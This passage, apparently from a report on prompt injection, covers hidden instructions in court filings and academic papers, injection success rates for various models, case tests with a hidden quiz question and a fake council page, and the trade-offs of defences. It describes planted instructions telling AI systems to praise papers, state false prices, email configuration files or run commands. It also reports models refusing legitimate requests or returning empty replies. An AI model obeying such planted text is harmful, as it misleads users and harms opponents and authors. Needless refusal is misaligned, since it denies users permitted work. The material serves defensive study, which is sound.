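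Connecticut already required people to verify what AI tools produce for their filings. Spader pointed out that this rule deals with unreliable output and does not cover someone who corrupts the input to another person's tool. He relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's general authority over its own proceedings. He also compared the text to a private message to the court, which is improper because the other side cannot answer it.

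The other side might have been the more likely victim. According to Harris Beach Murtha's article, lawyers now routinely run an opponent's documents through AI, and a hidden instruction could slant the summary without any sign of the cause. Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had given a similar warning about courts' own tools a year earlier. Some lawyers then tested the idea and found that some models exposed the hidden text and others did not, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026).

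Spader found no American decision on the subject, so he looked at one from Brazil, where the court did use AI. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers for a hidden instruction meant to get their petition read only superficially. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts the fine at about $16,000. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* calls the decision Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. Marques's *Prompt injection* reports that the court's own AI system, Galileu, detected the text. Brazilian labour courts use Galileu to help draft rulings, so the instruction could have done damage.

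A week before that ruling, an advisory centre for the courts of Minas Gerais, another Brazilian state, published guidance for judges. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) classifies hidden prompts as litigation in bad faith. It recommends penalties, human checks on everything the AI writes, and filters that remove hidden text from documents. The courts of Acre adopted the guidance in July, according to Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

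The guidance tells judges never to let an AI tool weigh evidence or decide the merits of a case. But it also offers a standard instruction that has the tool, when it finds an injection, draft a section condemning the party responsible and setting the maximum fine. A judge still has to approve the draft. However, a filing can contain such text innocently, for example when it quotes an opponent's hidden prompt as evidence, and a ready-made condemnation could make the judge less likely to check why the text is there.

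### The claim that the text is a trap

Some researchers defended their hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers, since it affects only those who break the rules by having an AI read the paper for them. Authors also have a real grievance, because a careless AI review can get years of work rejected and they usually can't prove that a machine wrote it. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 21% of reviews at one AI conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated.

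Lin replies that the wording shows the prompts were not traps. An author setting a real trap would request something useless to them, such as a review of a completely different paper, but all 18 papers contained requests for praise. Human reviewers write favourable reviews too, so an author who received one would not know whether the trap had worked, and would have little reason to complain if it had.

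ICML answers that one person's breach does not excuse another's. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer should refuse it. The trap defence also assumes that the reviewer is breaking a rule, but some reviewers are allowed to use AI, and a hidden request for praise corrupts their reviews just as easily. A survey of the top 100 medical journals, cited by Lin, found that 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Springer Nature permits some AI assistance, while Elsevier forbids it.

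Elliott made much the same argument in court, calling himself a "dutiful citizen" auditing its AI systems. He told Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, that either no AI read the filing and the text did nothing, or an AI read it and the audit succeeded. But the second outcome includes the case in which the AI obeyed, the court ruled in Elliott's favour and nobody discovered why, which would have harmed his opponent. An instruction to insert a harmless odd word would have tested the court's systems without that risk.

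Spader thought that Elliott could have raised the court's use of AI openly, and took the concealment as evidence of malice. That argument is weaker against a genuine trap, because a reviewer could avoid a visible one. Researchers could get around this difficulty by telling the conference's organisers about a neutral trap in advance, so that the organisers know its purpose and can act on the result. The organisers can also set the trap themselves.

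### Hidden text planted by the organisers

For its 2026 conference, ICML let reviewers choose between two policies, one forbidding AI and one allowing it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI had to work under the ban. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper for any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review.

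Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how this identified AI-written reviews. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, which makes about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If a reviewer's own prose happened to contain ten of the dictionary's phrases, those would make 45 pairs, and the chance that one was the pair assigned to that paper would be about one in 320 million. They put the chance of even one false match across all the reviews written under the ban at one in 10,000. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text.

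The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted the reviews. ICML expects each paper's authors to nominate a reviewer in return for having their work reviewed, according to its account of the 2026 process. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing on those terms, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers connected with those 398, about 2% of all submissions.

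Agarwal and colleagues say the method mostly catches people who give a model the whole paper and paste its answer into the form. A reviewer could remove the text or rewrite the review, so the 1% is a minimum. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the reviews.

These 795 reviews show more convincingly than any of the laboratory scores that hidden text in a paper can steer the AI tools reviewers actually use. The organisers' instruction was an indirect injection, because the reviewers had not intended their assistants to follow it. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models obeyed it more than 80% of the time. But adding two phrases to a review does not change its judgement of the paper, and a model that follows that instruction may not follow one to change its verdict.

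The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also planted hidden text in 2026 to enforce a ban on uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from several reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey thought the tactic blamed reviewers too much and would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replied that he had rarely seen such strong support for a measure, because people were tired of reviews pasted from AI.

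Auer converted a paper to another file format, which made the hidden text visible, and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He changed his mind only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. Authors would then have been penalized for injections they did not write, in a field that now treats such injections as misconduct.

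NeurIPS replied individually to reviewers who noticed the text, and told The Transmitter that discussing it in detail would make it less effective. ICML's results cast some doubt on this, because its method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people. A general notice that organisers may mark papers would probably help some careless reviewers avoid detection, but it would protect authors from Auer's mistake.

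ICLR required reviewers at its 2026 conference to disclose any use of AI and to take responsibility for what it wrote. Lin reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper submitted to its 2026 conference an official AI review alongside the human ones. Authors there know that a model will read their paper, which makes planting hidden text more tempting. But the AI reviews contain no scores for that text to raise, and the organisers can compare each file's text with what appears on the page before the model reads it.

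## How often current models obey, and what defences cost

When ICML's organisers tested their hidden request to include two odd phrases in a review, most leading models obeyed it more than 80% of the time. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model followed planted instructions in about one attempt in a thousand. The two results come from different models and different kinds of instruction. ICML's phrases were harmless, while Anthropic's figure covers attempts to make an agent leak files, destroy data or send money. Interpreting a success rate requires knowing what the instruction asked for, how many attempts the attacker had and which defences were on.

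### Success rates for leading models

The one-in-a-thousand figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The test uses attacks from public competitions, organised by the security company Gray Swan, in which people try to misdirect leading models with planted text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, have published a study of one competition. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models and tried them in 37 scenarios where an agent wrote code, used other software tools or operated a computer through its screen.

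The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is uneven because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection filters, while Anthropic understands that the other models were tested through their public services, which may have had extra protection.

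The Claude models had filters for dangerous requests about biology and hacking. When a filter blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. The substitution made little difference, as attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs with the older model and four of 5,471 runs with Fable 5.1 itself. With only five successes, the true rate could easily be half or twice the published one.

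The rate also depended on what the agent was doing. After 15 attempts, it was 4.1% when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and zero when it used other tools. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported a much wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed few of OpenAI's tests when the injection came directly through the chat, but more when it came through tools and outside content.

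The rates above may not hold for newer models such as Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days after Anthropic's results, and it describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, announcing it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Ranking the developers by their own figures is also difficult. VentureBeat compared the published safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in June 2026 and found that they differed too much for a quick comparison.

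Even figures for the same model can change when the test changes. In July 2026, The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0% and Fable 5's as 2.8%, less than half the rates in Anthropic's September table. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began to include answers from the substitute model. Comparisons within one version of the test are more reliable, and they show rapid progress. In July, the rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, it was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

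Gray Swan selected these attacks, so they are stronger than a typical planted sentence. But nobody had tailored them to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors had attacked directly. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

An independent test in August 2026 supports that warning. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Opus 5 in Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves the agent's actions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that a security researcher's attack, designed for this product, then succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Each run began with a request to summarise a website. Both results can be correct, because a product can resist 72 prepared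 scenarios and still fail against a tailored attack.

All these tests concern harmful actions. A model that refuses to send a stranger the user's files might still copy a false date into a summary. Khodayari and colleagues' tests of summaries are closer to the harms in this report, and the two commercial models they tested followed the planted text in 0.6% of runs. The instructions in those runs came from ordinary websites, so most had probably never worked on any system.

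### From one attempt to many

The rates rise from left to right in Anthropic's table because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In older results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported by The Decoder, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. For ten attempts, this formula gives 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, which is close to the measured rate. For 100 attempts it gives 99%, which is much too high.

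| Attempts | Measured rate | Formula, with p = 4.7% | Invented mixture of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 32.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 50.0% |

The attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The last column shows what would happen if half the tasks were completely safe and each attempt on the other half had a 10% chance of success. A single attempt would then succeed 5% of the time on average. With repeated attempts, the success rate would level off at 50%, because further attempts on the safe tasks achieve nothing. The measured rates follow a similar pattern. So even when the average is low, there can be a few tasks on which a patient attacker will almost certainly succeed.

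A job applicant usually gets one injection attempt per application, while someone sending bulk email gets one per inbox. If an injected email has a 0.1% chance of working on each assistant, sending it to 1,000 people produces one success on average, and the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one. Each recipient's risk is still 0.1%. The outcomes may not be independent here either, since every assistant reads the same words. The email could fail everywhere, or work on a large share of the assistants that run on one model.

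### A quiz and a council page

Two small tests from autumn 2026 illustrate what a success rate can miss. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, and asked for complete worked answers. He also gave them a version that looked the same on the page, but its file contained a sixth question invisible to a person reading the page. Both assistants solved the extra question correctly.

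Both assistants noted that the sixth question was missing from the printed page, and neither visibly followed the file's other planted instructions, such as a request to identify the model. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as "document content, not instructions", but it still solved the sixth question.

Howard argues that the hidden question changed what the assistants treated as their task. That is fair, but if a formatting error had hidden the sixth question, the teacher would have wanted it answered. An algebra question in an algebra quiz looks like part of the task, unlike an instruction to email private files, which would look suspicious in any document. A test that counts harmful actions would miss this case, because the only damage was one unnecessary answer. Howard ran each version once with each assistant, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how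 often.

In the second test in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) briefly put a fake council page about bin collections online and asked his own AI system about the bins. The page priced a subscription at £52. It also contained six instructions for AI systems, including to tell him that the subscription was free, to email his configuration files to an outside address, and to run a command.

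Two of the six instructions never reached the model because the software that converts web pages into plain text left them out. The other four reached it looking like the rest of the page. Saxton asked his question in three ways, once through an agent that could send email and run commands. Each time, the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He then checked the system and found no new files, tasks or sent mail.

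If Saxton had not traced the text, he might have credited the model with resisting six instructions when it had read only four. The conversion software was not meant to stop injections, and a different program might have passed all six to the model. Three refusals are also weak evidence of how the model will handle the next page, as Saxton recognises.

### Marking text and training the model

Some defences try to stop the model from obeying planted text. The simplest is marking, in which the software labels a fetched page as outside material before the model reads it, either with a tag at each end or with a marker repeated throughout the text. The system prompt can then tell the model to use marked text for information only. Marking is easy to add, but it works only if the model treats marked text differently, and Ye and colleagues found that tags had almost no effect on how a small model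 classified text.

Training can teach the model to respect them. Developers give it many examples of documents containing instructions that conflict with the user's request, and reward answers that follow the user. The model gradually learns to rank instructions by their source. This addresses both kinds of harm, since a model that ignores a planted instruction will neither repeat its falsehood nor refuse because of it. SecAlign, a training method of this kind, nearly stopped jamming in Shafran and colleagues' tests.

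Neither method helps when a page contains only a false statement, because there is no instruction to ignore. Both can also make the model ignore instructions the user wanted it to follow, such as the steps in a company tutorial.

A model that resists one kind of manipulation may not resist another. Fable 5.1 has the best results in Gray Swan's test, but Anthropic found in a separate audit that the same underlying model was somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Colin Fraser made this kind of claim to the dealership's chatbot.

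### Filters that block too much

A detection filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that checks fetched text and flags anything resembling an injected instruction. Anthropic uses such filters in many of its products. In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a classifier also checks the action the model is about to take and blocks it if it looks dangerous, so an attack has to get past both the filter and the classifier.

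The second classifier does little to prevent false summaries. As a hypothetical example, suppose each classifier misses 10% of the attacks it is meant to catch, and their mistakes are independent. An injected instruction to delete files then gets past both 1% of the time, but an instruction to change a date in a summary gets through 10% of the time, because the second classifier blocks only dangerous actions and writing a summary isn't one.

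Filters also block harmless text. Because injections are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless documents than injected ones. Suppose an assistant reads a million documents, 100 of which contain an injection. A filter that catches 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other documents will block 95 injected documents and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked documents are harmless. Anyone who needed one of those harmless documents loses part of the service without any attack.

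The operator can make the filter less strict, but it will then miss more injections. Removing only the suspicious passage is a better compromise, since the assistant can still use the rest of the document. The assistant should also tell the user that a passage was removed, because an incomplete summary can mislead too.

A filter can block answers, just as planted documents can in company search. The security company Reco ran its own attacks on two Claude models and gave them nearly identical safety scores. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what it had found and why it was declining. In the prompt injection part of the test, Fable 5 returned nothing 52% of the time.

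Both models avoided the attack, so a safety score counts both as successes. But if a user asks for a summary of a document without knowing it contains planted text, an explanation is much more useful than an empty reply, because it identifies the document that caused the problem. The figures come from Reco, which sells security products. They describe responses to attacks, so they don't show how often ordinary users get an empty reply.

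Anthropic's own figures give some idea of how much defences disrupt ordinary use, although they concern filters against misuse rather than injection. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the model's safeguards would be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. It says that Fable 5.1's filters make fewer such mistakes but will still block some harmless uses. Anthropic passes requests blocked on Fable 5.1 to an older model, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

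Over-refusal can also come from the model itself. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests more reliably, but also refused more legitimate cybersecurity requests. The improvement against injection may not have caused the extra refusals, but a buyer who compared the two models only on injection would miss them.

### What permissions and caps can limit

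Limited permissions restrict the damage that a misdirected model can do. Saxton regards refusal as "a behaviour, not a control", so he does not rely on the model to refuse. Only one part of his system may read web pages, and it has no tools for changing anything. If another part reads a page anyway, a small program outside the model blocks that part from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of the run. The program follows a fixed rule, so the wording of a page cannot change what it blocks.

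In his test, this program never had to act. If the model had obeyed the page, the program should have stopped the attempts to send his files and run a command. It would have let the false price through, because an assistant that can answer questions needs no extra permission to write "free" instead of "£52".

Splitting the work between two agents, one that reads the page but cannot act and another that acts on its summary, does not solve this either. If the first agent reports a false price, the second will receive it as trusted input. The system is safer if the second agent takes important facts from a source that the page's author cannot edit, such as the company's list of agreed prices.

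Permissions protect integrity better when they restrict what the assistant reads, for example to a closed store of company documents, but the assistant can then answer fewer questions. Restricting actions also blocks some ordinary requests. Under Saxton's rule, an agent cannot read a web page and then email someone about it in the same run.

Caps on time, length and spending protect availability without detecting the injection, because they stop any task that runs too long or costs too much. They have no effect on whether an answer is true.

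A spending cap can itself cause an outage if all users share one budget. When a few misdirected tasks use up that budget, the service stops for everyone until someone adds money. Separate limits for each user or task confine the loss, but they also stop large legitimate jobs unless the operator provides a way to request a higher limit.

### Letting the user check

When an assistant displays its sources, the user can catch an altered answer that every other defence has missed. If Saxton's assistant had told him the subscription was free, he could have opened the page and seen £52. Checking the source works best when the planted text is invisible to people, because the page they see then contradicts the assistant. If the false claim is visible on the page, a user who follows the link will find the same claim there.

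The software should build the list of sources from its own record of what it fetched. In the Copilot test, the model wrote the citation, and a planted instruction made the model omit it. An instruction to the model cannot remove a list that the software writes, although the list may be long and include documents that didn't influence the answer.

The main drawback of showing users an answer's sources is the time it takes to check them. Few people open the sources they are offered, and an assistant that required them to check everything would save them little work. Checking makes most sense for answers that someone will act on, such as a supplier's new bank details. Saved memories need their own review, because an entry planted weeks earlier may not appear among the sources of today's answer. A refusal often has no sources to display, so this defence does little against injections that make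 the assistant refuse to answer.

### Whether the problem can be solved

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers will ever remove prompt injection completely, because models have no separate channel for instructions. NIST likewise says in its taxonomy that existing defences do not give full protection, and that designers can plan on the assumption that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text.

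OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved", and Anthropic has written that "No browser agent is immune", according to Vibe Agent Making, a site about AI agents.

Since then, Anthropic's results have made some people more optimistic. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic employee, calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. Cherny later argued that combining training, filters on incoming text and checks on actions could reduce the success rate of unfamiliar attacks to about zero.

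Zero successes in 129 scenarios does not prove that attacks are impossible. If the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because attackers look for the scenarios that testers left out. The researcher who broke Auto Mode did this within weeks of Cherny's claim.

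Many security specialists remain pessimistic. In August 2025, Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote this before the recent improvements, but five experts interviewed at a French security conference in October 2026 still thought that even the best models could not fend off injection (Boero, 2026, *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*).

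Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. Database programmers can rule out SQL injection with a method that works whatever the attacker types. Nobody has such a guarantee for language models, and Anthropic does not claim one. It argues that attacks can become rare enough for an agent's benefits to outweigh the risk, just as banks accept some fraud. That standard is reasonable for a recipe assistant but much harder to meet for an agent that controls payments, because one success in a thousand attempts may make an attack profitable.

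People disagree about how much supervision can be dropped when a model rarely obeys injected instructions. Auto Mode already approves actions that users once had to approve themselves. wunderwuzzi argues that it is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring what it does. That advice works well against file deletion and theft. Isolation cannot contain a false answer in the same way, because the answer has to leave the isolated environment to be useful. The remaining protection is to limit what anyone does based on that answer alone.
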